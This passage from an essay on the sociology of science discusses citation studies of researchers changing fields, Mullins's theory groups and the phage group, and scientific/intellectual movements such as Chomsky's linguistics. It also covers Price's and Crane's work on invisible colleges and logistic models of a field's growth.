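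They also examined which journals each paper cited together. Earlier research had found that highly cited papers tend to add a few unusual combinations to a largely conventional base. Papers with large pivots had the unusual combinations but less of the conventional base, as we might expect from authors who didn't know the field well. Yet among moderately conventional papers, adjusting for both features reduced the penalty only from 10.1 to 9.8 percentage points.

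Missing expertise seems the better explanation for most of the penalty, partly because reputation explains so little of it. It would also help explain why mathematicians who left crowded areas took longer to publish. But none of these studies measured what newcomers knew about their new subjects, so the case for missing expertise rests largely on ruling out other explanations.

### Forced moves and the pull of COVID-19

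Scientists may change direction because their work is already going badly, so Hill and colleagues looked for moves with an outside cause. When a journal retracts a paper, scientists who relied on it may have to work on something else. Hill and colleagues compared people who had cited a retracted paper, excluding its authors, with similar people who had cited other papers from the same journal and year.

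Among those who had cited the retracted paper at least twice, the average pivot rose by 0.037 and the chance of writing a highly cited paper fell by 0.7 percentage points, relative to the comparison group. That fall is much larger than the other results imply. If a full pivot lowers the chance by 5.3 points, a pivot of 0.037 should lower it by about 0.2.

Being forced to move may be worse than choosing to, since people who choose usually have an idea to pursue. But a retraction can also hurt scientists who stay, by taking away a result they needed. A smaller test followed 843 psychologists who had repeatedly cited studies that later failed to replicate. Their pivots rose by only 0.014, on a scale where 1 is a full pivot, but their chance of a highly cited paper fell by 1.5 percentage points. If pivoting caused that whole drop, a full pivot would reduce the chance by more than 100 points,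 which is impossible. The estimate is very imprecise, but it gives some reason to doubt that pivoting causes the whole loss after a retraction either.

COVID-19 instead pulled scientists towards a new subject. One researcher who had modelled crime began forecasting the spread of COVID-19, a pivot of 0.95. Another, who had worked on HIV and influenza vaccines, began working on a COVID-19 vaccine, a pivot of 0.51. The COVID-19 papers were too recent to have many citations, so Hill and colleagues judged them by how often their journals had published highly cited work.

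The penalty persisted among COVID-19 papers, even after adjustments for authors' previous success, career age, team size, new collaborators and funding, but it was less consistent. Larger pivots were associated with lower impact in 59.5 percent of the fields tested, compared with 89.5 percent for other papers from 2020. An urgent new problem may have helped newcomers from distant fields in some cases, but some fields had few COVID-19 papers, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

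*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) found that scientists can also do worse by staying close to their earlier work. It studied the deep learning revolution, in which large neural networks displaced many older methods in AI, and called this effect a "rigidity penalty". Most scientists kept a moderate overlap with their earlier work, but impact per author kept rising as the overlap fell below that level.

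This result seems to contradict Hill and colleagues, but their average covers all of science, most of which was not going through a revolution. Their measure also works less well in computer science. Databases often treat each year's conference proceedings as a new journal, so authors can appear to pivot when they publish at the same conference again. The three largest fields without a pivot penalty were all small areas of computing.

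### What happens after a star dies

Outsiders may also have good ideas for a field but stay away because of the people who lead it. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research, at a median age of 61. It used the text and keywords of papers to identify 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had worked, and compared them with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

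After a star's death, publications by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7 percent relative to the comparison subfields. Publications by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent, which was enough to offset the collaborators' decline within five years. The stars' subfields and the comparison subfields had followed similar trends before the deaths, and the rise also appeared when the star had died suddenly, so it is unlikely that the newcomers would have arrived anyway.

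The increase was largest among the most cited papers. The number of non-collaborators' papers in the top 1 percent for citations rose by about 38 percent, while the number in the bottom quarter showed no clear change. Many non-collaborators had already been working on related problems, but Azoulay and colleagues found that the growth came from scientists in other fields rather than from the star's rivals within the subfield. These newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions and drew on research from outside it.

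The stars seem to have kept others out mostly without trying to. Fewer than 1 percent of them sat on the panels that review NIH grant applications, and Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the prospect of challenging a leading figure was enough to deter outsiders. Outsiders entered mostly after the deaths of especially accomplished stars. They entered less where the star's collaborators formed a close group or controlled access to grants and journals.

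After a star scientist's death, total publications by other people in the subfield rose by only about 5 percent, an estimate too imprecise to rule out no change, and the counts leave out the star's own papers. The subfield gains new ideas but also loses whatever the star would have discovered. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that stars hold on to their positions "a bit too long", as Azoulay and colleagues suggested in an earlier version of their paper.

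### How both results can be true

Hill and colleagues estimated how well a distant move turns out on average, whereas Azoulay and colleagues counted what outsiders contributed after a barrier had fallen. Suppose outsiders write 1,000 papers a year in some area and 2.2 percent of them, or 22, are highly cited. If a barrier falls and outsiders write 1,300 papers with the same success rate, about 29 will be highly cited. The area gains about seven highly cited papers a year, although a typical outsider's paper is still less than half as likely as the average paper to be highly cited.

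The success rate may also rise if the barrier had been keeping out people with good ideas. Scientists who enter a field after a star scientist's death have chosen a particular opportunity, unlike those who must abandon a subject after a retraction.

The two studies also define an outsider very differently. In the study of star scientists, subfields averaged about 76 papers when the star died. A biologist could enter one from a neighbouring subfield and still cite mostly familiar journals, which Hill and colleagues would record as a small pivot. The success of these newcomers is therefore weak evidence of how well a physicist would do after moving into biology.

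Both studies rely mainly on citations, which may miss much of what newcomers contribute. A statistician who joins a biology department might improve dozens of colleagues' experiments and get little credit. Hill and colleagues also checked one kind of practical use and found that patents, too, cited papers with large pivots less often. This weakens the case that distant work is generally more useful than its citations suggest, but few scientific contributions lead to patents.

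Neither study can fully correct for who decides to move. Comparing papers by the same person accounts for lasting differences in ability, but not for scientists who try a distant subject because their old one has stopped producing results. Hill and colleagues also included only people with at least five publications, so they missed many who moved early, failed and left research.

The results are hardest to apply to a field that is only a few years old. Nearly everyone in such a field has recently come from another one, and there may be no leading figure to deter newcomers. The database would assign their papers to an older field and compare them with the papers there. If missing expertise causes most of the pivot penalty, the penalty should be smaller in a new field, because newcomers have less to learn and nobody is far ahead of them, but neither study tested this.

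## Theory groups and intellectual movements

Citation studies follow papers one at a time, so they can't show whether newcomers to a field stay together and train successors. The sociologist Nicholas Mullins thought that most groups of researchers fail, and he wanted to know what the successful ones had in common. *The development of a scientific specialty* (Mullins, 1972) traces a group of biologists, many of them former physicists, from a few scattered people to one of the founding groups of molecular biology. In a 1973 book, he applied the same model to American sociology. Sociologists use the term "theory group" for a group like this, whose members are connected and develop a shared theoretical programme.

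### Four ties and four stages

Mullins tracked four kinds of tie between scientists. Communication is serious discussion of current research, whatever the two people's rank, institution or discipline. Co-authorship is reporting results together. Apprenticeship is a teacher training and sponsoring a student, and colleagueship is working in the same laboratory. A pair can have several of these ties. For example, a student who works in the same laboratory as their supervisor, seriously discusses current research with them and publishes with them has all four.

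The pattern of ties shows which stage a group has reached. The table follows Harvey's account of the model.

| Stage | Ties between members | What must happen for the group to go further |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Few or none. Two or more established scientists see a problem in a similar new way, but they may never have been in touch. | Like-minded researchers gather around a promising piece of work. |
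| Network | Pairs and threes communicate regularly, but the pairings keep changing. | The group makes a research breakthrough and states its programme. |
| Cluster | Three or more scientists with PhDs, and their students, work closely at one or a few institutions and often publish together. | Students succeed in their own right and find posts elsewhere. |
| Specialty | Members at many institutions know some of one another's work, and those institutions regularly train and recruit new members. | |

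The network stage resembles a smaller version of what Price and Crane called an invisible college. People in a network hardly think of themselves as a group, but people in a cluster do, and both they and outsiders often have a name for it.

Suppose that ten researchers in the network stage include two groups of three and one pair who are in regular touch. That makes seven ties out of a possible 45 and leaves two people with none. If six of the ten then join one laboratory and all work together, those six alone have 15 ties. But if the specialty grows to 200 people and each keeps in touch with ten others, only about 5 percent of the 19,900 possible pairs have a tie. Mullins thought successful groups lose their community spirit in this way.

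### What a group needs

A group needs an intellectual leader, whose work the others gather around, and an organizational leader, who finds money and posts and brings people together. One person can do both jobs. The group also needs a training centre, because a group that never meets in one place has trouble teaching its methods. Mullins gave students a large part in the model. He argued that few scientists in any field have graduate students, and that those few usually do most of the research.

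An early success gives other people a reason to join while the group still has few jobs to offer. A programme statement, which sets out what kind of work the group will do and how, lets students choose a problem without asking the leader. Mullins thought luck could play a part, but he suspected that the most important factor was whether a group had a new theoretical orientation to guide it. Scientists who only moved from one empirical problem to the next would, he thought, be less likely to form a coherent group.

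These conditions are sensible, but some are easier to test than others. A historian can date a summer school or a programme statement, but would find it much harder to identify the intellectual leaders without knowing whose ideas won.

### The phage group

Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that attack bacteria. Max Delbrück, a German physicist who had become interested in heredity, thought they were about the simplest system for studying the gene. Edgar and Wood, in *Genetics and Development at the Threshold of Life*, described T4, the most closely studied phage. The first new virus is complete 23 minutes after T4 infects a bacterium, and by 35 minutes the cell has burst and released more than a hundred. An experimenter could therefore follow several generations in an afternoon.

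In Mullins's first stage, from about 1935 to 1945, biochemists, geneticists, structural chemists and X-ray crystallographers were trying to understand the large molecules of living things, but they had no particular contact with one another. Some wanted to know the physical structure of these molecules, while others, including Delbrück, wanted to know how the molecules carried information from one generation to the next.

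Harvey objects that the people at the centre were never as scattered as this suggests. According to Harvey, Delbrück, Leo Szilard and other physicists had decided by 1934 that the future of their kind of physics lay in taking over part of biology. Harvey also cites a 1966 description of Delbrück's later campaign for phage research in the United States as a "plot", but by then the campaign was known to have succeeded, and people remember plans more clearly when the plans have worked. Even so, a deliberate move by a few physicists differs from the beginning described in the model, where scientists come to a similar view separately and find one another afterwards.

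Around 1940, Delbrück began working with Salvador Luria, an Italian refugee who had trained as a doctor. The group's early success came in 1943, when the two showed that bacteria become resistant to phages through chance mutations, not in response to an attack. But the war and their posts at different universities kept most phage workers apart, and Mullins found little systematic communication among them until 1946.

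By then Delbrück had realized that he would not normally get enough students soon enough to keep up the momentum, so he set up a summer course on phages at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island. In Harvey's chronology, Delbrück, Luria and the American bacteriologist Alfred Hershey began recruiting systematically in 1946, mainly through this course. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger's 1944 book *What Is Life?* had also helped by making heredity look like a problem for physicists.

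Mullins found that more than 40 percent of the network's members were physicists. Recruitment was higher than at any other stage, but turnover was high too, and most of the earliest members left. At any moment the network consisted mainly of groups of two or three. A specialty still grew out of it, but a count of the people entering phage research in those years would have been a poor guide to how many were building a career in it.

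As the network became a cluster, phage workers developed shared beliefs, norms about what research to do and how to present it, and even a common style of life. Other scientists came to recognize them as a group. Cold Spring Harbor offered seminars, postdoctoral money and flexible short-term funds. Delbrück moved to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in the late 1940s, where he could recruit his own graduate students. Jean Weigle, a former physics professor in Geneva, joined him there in 1948.

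The Caltech group also continued after its founder, Delbrück, turned to studying how fungi respond to light in the late 1950s. Robert Edgar took over the phage work, and in 1960 he and Richard Epstein began to use mutations that stop a virus from growing under some conditions but not others, which let them study genes the virus can't do without. By 1968, according to Edgar and Wood, many of the leading people in molecular biology had passed through the group as students or postdocs. Both had worked in the group, so they had some reason to judge it generously, but the Nobel Prize that Delbrück, Luria and Hershey shared the next year seems to support their assessment.

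Molecular biology also had founders outside the phage group. James Watson was Luria's first graduate student, but he went to Cambridge and worked among crystallographers before he and Francis Crick found the structure of DNA in 1953. A working group under the Nobel laureate John Kendrew concluded in 1968 that much of molecular biology was inseparable from biochemistry, and that many biochemists resented the name because they felt they had been in the field first. The phage group's history can explain how one set of people became a lasting part of the new science, but not the science as a whole.

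### Kuhn, resources and the wider world

Mullins's model fits only loosely with Kuhn's account of science, though he presented it as the social side of that account. In Kuhn's normal science, a community works hard on an agreed set of puzzles. Mullins's normal stage has no community and little coordinated effort, so it is closer to what Kuhn's followers call pre-paradigmatic. Puzzle-solving in Kuhn's sense appears only in Mullins's last stage. Mullins also left out the anomalies and crises that start a revolution in Kuhn's theory. Harvey thinks the model would fit better with the philosopher Imre Lakatos's idea of a research programme, a series of theories that share a core of assumptions.

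Mullins's observations about ties and stages don't depend on the link to Kuhn. But without that link, he couldn't explain why some programmes produce results and others don't. The sociologist Marcello Truzzi complained in 1974 that Mullins's book was really about associations of scientific workers, not theories.

A more serious gap in the model is that Mullins made money, posts and a training centre conditions of success but did not try to explain how scientists get them. He also claimed that neither individual personalities nor the wider society are needed to explain how a group moves from one stage to the next. That is hard to believe of the phage group, which owed so much to Delbrück's energetic recruiting and to the refugees who left Europe in the 1930s.

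The model did not fit the facts well in sociology. Mullins linked the decline of Chicago's sociology department in the 1930s to the death of the philosopher George Herbert Mead. Harvey points out that Mullins did not mention the Depression or the 1934 retirement of Robert Park, one of the department's leading sociologists. Mullins also treated Everett Hughes and Howard Becker as followers of Herbert Blumer, although Becker had been Hughes's student and Hughes did not share Blumer's approach.

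These mistakes are partly due to Mullins's rules for grouping theorists. He treated two theorists as similar if they cited similar sources, if they were colleagues or teacher and student, or if they or others considered them similar. Nearly any two sociologists from the same department would satisfy one of these rules. Kuhn noted that even the phage group got its name and its list of members largely in retrospect. A historian who works backwards from a known success can find a network behind almost any success.

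### Elite and revolutionary groups

In *Coherent Social Groups in Scientific Change* (1972), Mullins and the psychologist Belver Griffith argued more generally that small, consciously organized groups bring about major changes in science, and that only some of these groups fight their parent discipline.

An elite group works on problems that the parent discipline already values. Its members publish in the leading journals and get good posts, and other scientists admire them even without understanding the details of their work. The members of a revolutionary group reject what the parent discipline regards as good work. They expect hostility, often get it, and tend to set up their own journals and meetings. This contrast partly matches Bourdieu's distinction between succession and subversion, but Griffith and Mullins applied theirs to groups, whereas Bourdieu described the choices of individuals.

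The most obvious explanation for why a group becomes revolutionary is that the discipline shuts it out. If journals reject its papers and departments won't hire its students, its members have little to lose by attacking the establishment. Testing this explanation requires finding out whether journals and departments turned the group away before its attacks began.

### Murray's test in linguistics

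In *Theory Groups and the Study of Language in North America*, the sociologist Stephen Murray (1994) formalized Griffith and Mullins's theory and applied it to linguistics. His cases ranged from isolated scholars to groups that dominated whole disciplines. He deliberately included theorists who never attracted a group, which makes the book a much better test of the theory than Mullins's own histories.

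The most famous case is Noam Chomsky, whose *Syntactic Structures* (1957) treated grammar as a system of formal rules for generating sentences. Linguists often refer to what followed as the Chomskyan revolution. The established linguists of the time followed Leonard Bloomfield. They had worked mostly on the sounds of languages and the structure of words, and most were behaviourists, who distrusted any talk of what goes on in the mind. The usual story would lead us to expect them to try to stop Chomsky.

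Murray found that the Bloomfieldians promoted Chomsky, above all Bernard Bloch, who edited the profession's leading American journal, *Language*, from 1940 to 1965. Bloch asked Chomsky for book reviews in 1953 and had him refereeing articles by 1954. When *Syntactic Structures* appeared, Bloch printed a long, admiring review within months, although the reviewer, Robert Lees, worked at the same institution as Chomsky. In 1959 Bloch published Chomsky's ferocious attack on a book by the behaviourist B. F. Skinner. The only known rejection of a linguistics paper by Chomsky came from a rival journal, *Word*, whose editor, André Martinet, thought the paper kept too many of the Bloomfieldians' formalist prejudices.

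The bitter quarrels came later, in the 1960s, when Chomsky and his students rejected the Bloomfieldians' analysis of speech sounds. By then they already had a doctoral programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and regular access to *Language*. The group had never been excluded, so its revolutionary talk can't have been a response to exclusion. It began as an elite group and became revolutionary as it grew stronger, so whether it fits Griffith and Mullins's first category or their second depends on the year.

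The warm welcome for Chomsky's early work on syntax may have a simpler explanation. Bloomfield's followers had mostly put off studying sentences until they had dealt with sounds and words, and they had no settled theory of syntax to defend. The older linguists resisted his later work on sounds because, unlike the early work, it made their training less valuable. This suggests that the reaction to a new group depends less on how radical its ideas are than on whether those ideas devalue other people's skills.

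Murray compared Chomsky's group with two groups in anthropology whose leaders also finished their doctorates in the mid-1950s. Members of one, the ethnography of speaking, stressed how much they were building on tradition. Some people called the other, ethnoscience, a "new ethnography". All three recruited while American universities were expanding quickly, so differences in the number of jobs probably don't explain why they described themselves so differently. In the last chapter Murray simplified the model, which suggests that it had more conditions than the cases required.

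### Radio astronomers and optical astronomers

Radio astronomy became a specialty without a revolt. It studies the radio waves that reach the Earth from the sun, stars and galaxies. In Britain it began largely with physicists who had worked on radar during the Second World War. David Edge and Michael Mulkay told its history in *Astronomy Transformed* (1976). Edge had been a radio astronomer, who earned his doctorate at Cambridge in 1959, so he knew many of the people involved. This gave the study unusual access, though an insider may also remember the field as friendlier than it was.

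Many of the early radio astronomers knew little astronomy. Established astronomers mostly cooperated with them instead of dismissing them as engineers. In 1955 Caltech, whose astronomers used the largest optical telescope in the world, hired John Bolton and Gordon Stanley from Australia to start a radio astronomy programme.

The fiercest arguments were between radio astronomers. Martin Ryle's group at Cambridge had published a catalogue of radio sources and used it to draw conclusions about the history of the universe. In a 1957 reply from Sydney, quoted in CavMag's *Tuning in to the cosmos*, Bernard Mills and Bruce Slee attributed most of the discrepancies between the two groups' results to errors in the Cambridge catalogue and said the conclusions were "without foundation". The groups disagreed about whose measurements were correct, but neither was trying to overthrow astronomy.

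Radio astronomers also had little reason to take anything from optical astronomers. They had posts in physics departments, and their telescopes added to what could be observed without making optical telescopes obsolete. Optical astronomers therefore lost very little by welcoming them, unlike the German philosophers, who were losing chairs to the experimental psychologists they petitioned against. Money was plentiful too. In 1956 the Cambridge group moved to a disused wartime bomb store with a grant of £100,000 from the electronics company Mullard. British research funding then almost doubled in real terms by 1970, growing by about 5 percent a year.

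Radio astronomy supports some of Mullins's conditions, since Ryle at Cambridge and Bernard Lovell at Manchester were strong leaders with places to train students. But it counts against his suggestion that a new theoretical orientation matters most, because radio astronomers started with a technique and learned afterwards what they could use it for. A group may not need a theory if it has an instrument that nobody else knows how to use.

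### Frickel and Gross's four propositions

The sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross wanted a theory that covered resources and opposition as well as ties between scientists. In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (Frickel and Gross, 2005), they combined existing case studies with research on social movements such as the campaign for civil rights. They defined a scientific or intellectual movement as a collective effort, lasting a limited time, to pursue a fairly coherent research programme against resistance from others in the field. They called such movements political because their success would change who gets posts, money and attention. Concept Cartography's *scientific/intellectual movement (sim)* gives the movements that became gender studies, disability studies and indigenous studies as examples.

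Radio astronomy was not a movement by this definition, and generative grammar was barely one in 1957. The theory therefore applies to only some new specialties, and we should not expect it to explain those that other scientists welcomed.

Frickel and Gross put forward four propositions, each on the assumption that other things are equal:

1. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status people have complaints about the main tendencies in their field.
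2. It is more likely to succeed if its members can get key resources, such as jobs, research money, prestige and space in journals.
3. It is more likely to succeed if it has more local settings, such as laboratories and graduate departments, where members spend time with possible recruits.
4. Its success depends on whether members can frame its ideas so that they match the concerns of other people in the field.

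The second proposition fills the gap that Mullins left, but it implies that scarce jobs can both help and hinder a movement. *R5* (2023), a set of reader's notes on the article, records Frickel and Gross's view that a tight job market breeds dissent, which helps a movement, but that the movement's members must eventually get secure academic posts for it to succeed. A shortage of jobs could therefore produce many movements and cause most of them to fail. This seems plausible, but it means we can't make a clear prediction from the state of the job market alone. We would also need to know whether jobs were scarce when the movement began and plentiful later, and for whom.

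The phage course illustrates the third proposition. Young scientists who might never have read a paper on phages spent weeks doing experiments with people devoted to them. Wundt's laboratory in Leipzig had worked in much the same way. The proposition also helps explain why a movement with good ideas but no graduate students, such as one led from someone's home study, may leave few followers.

Framing includes how members describe themselves, how they distinguish the movement from its rivals, and the history they tell of its origins. Delbrück could present phages to physicists as the simplest case of a deep problem, which is where physicists like to start. Chomsky's early work pleased the linguists he would later attack because it looked formal and mathematical. But good framing is easy to recognize after people have joined. To test the proposition, a researcher would have to judge how well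 a movement's message suited its audience before seeing the response.

Members of a movement may also write its history as a story of heroic founders to strengthen the group's identity. Sociologists who later rely on that history will see the group as more united than it was. Much of what Mullins knew about the phage group came from secondary sources.

In an interview, *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014), Frickel said that ideas win when their champions build networks and alliances, and that new ideas are necessary but not sufficient. This is close to Ben-David and Collins's premise about psychology. He also said that other scholars had mostly extended the theory rather than challenged it. John Parker and Edward Hackett, for instance, added an account of how emotions help movements grow. Frickel found this encouraging, but the theory may have gone mostly unchallenged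 because it is so broad that it is hard to contradict.

### Do eminent scientists or newcomers move first?

In their first proposition, Frickel and Gross expected movements to begin with people near the top. This conflicts with the marginality thesis and with Kuhn's view that new paradigms come from people who are young or new to a field.

Frickel and Gross reasoned that breaking with the mainstream is riskier for young researchers. A tenured professor with a famous name can survive losing grants, friends and reputation, but a young researcher may not get a job at all. Frickel and Gross also doubted that anyone takes such a risk only to gain prestige, and thought leaders must have a genuine complaint. The opposing argument is that young researchers are more likely to break away because they have invested less. A professor who has spent thirty years on a method loses more than a student does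 if the method turns out to be wrong.

Chomsky fits neither view well. He was 28 and almost unknown when *Syntactic Structures* came out, which supports Kuhn. But the most powerful editor in his field helped him, and no eminent linguist seems to have started the movement because of a grievance. Chomsky's own side made the open complaints, after it had gained standing. This case suggests that established people can matter a great deal as sponsors without a grievance of their own.

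Delbrück is closer to Bourdieu's picture of a founder who has plenty of scientific capital but is out of place. He was in his thirties and new to biology, but he had worked with some of the best physicists in Europe. Both sides of the dispute can cite him, because "marginal" can mean low in rank or new to the subject, and he was only new to the subject.

The same ambiguity affects Azoulay and colleagues' study of subfields after the death of a star scientist. The outsiders who did well in these subfields came from other fields, where some of them may have been eminent too. Their success is evidence against relying on a subfield's own leaders for new ideas, but not evidence that junior people lead movements.

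One of Frickel and Gross's own examples is also awkward. Harold Garfinkel opposed the theories of Talcott Parsons and founded ethnomethodology, the study of the methods people use to make sense of everyday life. According to Mullins, whom Harvey quotes, Parsons had trained Garfinkel at Harvard. Garfinkel became eminent largely because of ethnomethodology, so if we count him as a high-status founder, we are using the movement's success to explain how it began.

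According to *R5*, Frickel and Gross also thought that well-connected young scholars were nearly as well placed to lead as senior ones. They expected younger people to be more likely to lead movements internal to academic life, and older people to lead those tied to wider social movements, because older people could risk becoming political more safely. This makes the theory more realistic but harder to refute, because an eminent founder and a well-connected young one would both fit it.

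The claim about politics seems wrong for the late 1960s. African American studies and women's studies grew out of social movements, and students did much of the pushing for them. At San Francisco State College, students went on strike for months in 1968 and 1969 to demand a Black studies department, and they got one. These students were far from the top of the academic hierarchy, so the case weakens the proposition about status. It still supports the proposition about resources, because the students could not have hired the faculty themselves.

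Case histories can't settle the question, because they mostly record successes. Suppose a field has 100 senior and 1,000 junior researchers, and over ten years 4 seniors and 20 juniors try to start a movement. Two attempts from each group succeed. Most of those who tried were junior, but seniors were twice as likely to try (4 percent against 2 percent) and five times as likely to succeed when they did. A historian who sees only the successes will find two founders from each group, and may conclude that rank makes no difference.

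The proposition is about who tries to start a movement, so testing it would require a list of attempts, including failed ones, and a measure of each person's standing at the time. Studies of individual moves don't provide this. For example, younger and less productive mathematicians were more willing to leave a crowded area, but most of those who left joined existing fields rather than starting movements.

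Frickel told Muehlhauser that he wanted to collect roughly this kind of data. Researchers who study protest go through old newspapers and code each strike or march by its size, length and outcome. They have found that protests come in waves. Frickel suspected that new fields do too, with one wave in the 1930s, which included social psychology and criminology, and another in the 1970s. He had not yet found a systematic way to identify intellectual movements, though he thought publication records might help. Failed movements would be the hardest to find, since many may have left only a few papers and no name to search for.

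## Invisible colleges and logistic growth

Frickel thought that publication records might show new fields forming in waves. Price had already used them to measure how fast science grows, and he believed that small groups of researchers who kept in close touch did much of the newest research. Crane argued that contacts between researchers explain the shape of a field's growth.

### Price's growth curves

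Price (1965) reported in *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science* that the numbers of scientists and papers had doubled every 10 to 15 years since Newton's time. Doubling every 15 years means 20 doublings in three centuries, which is about a million-fold increase.

Price thought that old papers led to new ones. The average paper received about one citation a year and a new paper cited about 12 earlier ones, so every 12 existing papers would produce one new paper a year, and the literature would grow by about 8 percent a year. But these figures would be consistent whatever caused the growth. If new papers still cited 12 earlier ones and the literature grew by only 4 percent a year, the average paper would receive about half a citation a year.

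Science can't grow exponentially forever, because everyone would eventually be a scientist. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), Price argued that science follows a logistic curve, which starts nearly exponential, slows and levels off at a ceiling. The foreword to a later edition, *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, treats this pattern as more important than the amount of growth. By 1965 Price believed that the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries had been falling behind the old trend since about 1950. He expected their growth to come close to breaking down within 30 to 45 years of that date.

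Growth also left scientists with too many papers to read and too many colleagues to know. Price thought that leading researchers coped by forming invisible colleges, informal networks of about 100 people working in the same area. *Invisible college* (Harvey, 2012) quotes his description of how they sent each other unpublished drafts and travelled around a circuit of research centres and summer schools, until "everybody who is anybody has worked with everybody else". Citations seemed to show these groups too. Recent papers formed clumps, with heavy citation between papers in the same clump, and a typical clump contained the work of 50 to 200 authors. But people can cite each other without having been in touch, so someone had to ask scientists whether they were in contact.

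### Crane's mathematicians and rural sociologists

Crane studied 102 authors in mathematics who worked on finite groups, an area of algebra, and 221 in rural sociology who worked on how farmers take up new crops and methods. She combined publication records with questionnaires about informal discussions of research, joint papers, thesis directors, and the people who had influenced each author's work.

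A blog post on the rural sociologists, *Diana Crane* (2011), lists the five groups into which Crane divided them.

| Group | Papers in the area | Still working in it | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| High producers | More than 10 | Yes | 8 |
| Medium producers | 4 to 10 | Yes | 11 |
| Aspirants | Fewer than 4 | Yes | 33 |
| Defectors | 4 to 10 | No | 9 |
| Transients | Fewer than 4 | No | 86 |

The groups add up to 147 people, presumably those who answered. Almost two thirds of them had left the area, most after publishing very little. Price had noticed the same turnover across science. He suggested that the number of authors might grow by 7 percent a year because 17 percent arrive and 10 percent leave.

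About half the people the rural sociologists named had never published in the area. But few of these outsiders were named often, and only one received more than ten mentions. Many of the sociologists named the same few highly productive researchers in the area, who had also supervised or written papers with many of the others. So outsiders brought in ideas, but no group of outsiders had as much influence as the area's own leaders.

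Crane also counted indirect ties, using a method from the sociologist James Coleman. The method starts with a table *A* that has a 1 in row *i* and column *j* if person *i* named person *j*, and a 0 otherwise. Multiplying the table by itself gives a second table, *A*², which counts the two-step routes from one person to another. If Ann named Bob and Bob named Carol, *A*² counts a route from Ann to Carol, even if they have never met. Multiplying *A*² by *A* gives the number of three-step routes.

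A few well-known people can connect a large group in this way. If 30 newcomers each name one of two leaders, and the leaders name each other, every newcomer is within two steps of both leaders, even though no two newcomers know each other. If the leaders leave, all these ties disappear. Crane called such a group a social circle, because people in it can influence others they have never met.

The high producers' position doesn't show that they caused the area to grow. The Matthew effect would also lead people to name famous colleagues when asked who had influenced them. Only someone who stays in an area for a long time can publish more than ten papers there, so we would expect all the high producers to have stayed.

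In *Invisible Colleges* (1972), Crane combined the survey results with Kuhn's account of science in a model with four stages.

| Stage | State of knowledge | Ties between researchers | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A new paradigm appears | Few or none | Slow |
| 2 | Normal science | Groups of collaborators, joined by an invisible college | Nearly exponential |
| 3 | Researchers have solved the major problems, and anomalies appear | More specialization and more controversy | Slowing |
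| 4 | Exhaustion or crisis | Members leave | Flat or falling |

Unlike Mullins's stages, these include a decline. According to Harvey, Crane also argued that areas whose researchers have little personal contact grow linearly, adding about the same number of papers each year.

Crane thought an invisible college must also stay open to other areas. She contrasted it with a school, whose members accept a leader's ideas uncritically and may start their own journal to avoid outside referees. She compared schools to religious sects and suggested that the followers of B. F. Skinner in psychology had some features of one.

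### Why recruitment by contact gives an S-shaped curve

Let *N* be the number of people working in a field and *K* the number who could ever join it. Suppose that each member regularly meets people from this pool at random and that some of those who have not yet joined then do so. When the field is small, nearly everyone a member meets is a possible recruit. When it is half full, half of those people have already joined. If each member of a very small field brings in *r* new people a year, the field grows at the rate

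d*N*/d*t* = *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*)

With *K* = 1,000 and *r* = 0.5, a field of 10 people gains about 5 a year. A field of 500 gains 125 a year, which is the fastest it will ever grow, and a field of 900 gains only 45. The solution of the equation is the logistic curve,

*N*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + *Ae*^(−*rt*))

where *A* = (*K* − *N*₀)/*N*₀ and *N*₀ is the number of people at the start. Growth from half the ceiling to nine tenths of it takes about 3.2 times the original doubling time, whatever the ceiling is. This is close to the factor of three that Price used to forecast the end of growth.

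Contact between members of a field and potential recruits produces the S shape. If a government agency instead hired ten people into the field each year, regardless of how many were already there, the field would grow in a straight line. If every potential recruit read the same advertisement and had the same chance of joining each year, growth would be fastest at the start, when the most people had yet to join.

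Rural sociologists knew this curve well from studying farmers. In a study that started much of their research, Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross asked 259 Iowa farmers when they began planting hybrid corn. According to the encyclopedia article *Agricultural Innovation*, about 10 percent had adopted it by 1933, about 40 percent by 1936, and all but two by 1941. Neighbours' experience seemed to be critical to adoption.

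The logistic equation can be checked against these figures by rearranging it as

ln(*N*/(*K* − *N*)) = *rt* − ln *A*

The left side should rise in a straight line over time. A line through the figures for 1933 and 1936 gives *r* of about 0.6 and predicts that 93 percent of the farmers would have adopted the corn by 1941. The actual figure was 99 percent. The prediction is fairly good, but the ceiling was known in advance to be all 259 farmers, whereas nobody knows how many people could join a scientific field.

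An S-shaped curve can also arise without contact. Hybrid corn may have become worthwhile for a few farms early, for most a few years later and for a few last. The total number of adopters would then follow an S-shaped curve even if the farmers never spoke to each other.

Crane looked for better evidence of contact by examining every publication in the rural sociologists' area over 25 years (Crane-Hervé and Lécuyer 1969, *La diffusion des innovations scientifiques*). The most widely used new ideas seemed to have spread by personal influence, and they spread this way only if highly visible scientists were associated with them. About a third of the new ideas appeared when only 5 percent of the eventual authors had published. In the last decade of the period, researchers both produced and adopted fewer new ideas. This fits the model, but the early authors may also have taken the easiest ideas,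 leaving fewer for later authors to find, however well connected they were.

### Adding people who leave

The simple equation assumes that nobody leaves, although most of Crane's rural sociologists did. Later models of how ideas spread borrow a remedy from epidemiology, where people recover from a disease as well as catch it. Let *b* be the yearly rate at which each member recruits others into a small field, and *q* the share of members who quit each year. If people who quit can later return, then

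d*N*/d*t* = *bN*(1 − *N*/*K*) − *qN*

A small field now grows at the rate *b* − *q*, and it levels off at *K*(1 − *q*/*b*) instead of *K*. With Price's rates of 17 percent arriving and 10 percent leaving, it would at first grow 7 percent a year and level off at 41 percent of the people who could have joined. If only 5 percent left each year, it would at first grow 12 percent a year and level off at 71 percent, so keeping people raises both the field's growth rate and its final size.

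If people who quit never return and nobody new enters the pool, the number of active researchers rises to a peak and then falls, like the number of sick people in an epidemic. This is closer to Crane's fourth stage than a logistic curve, which never falls.

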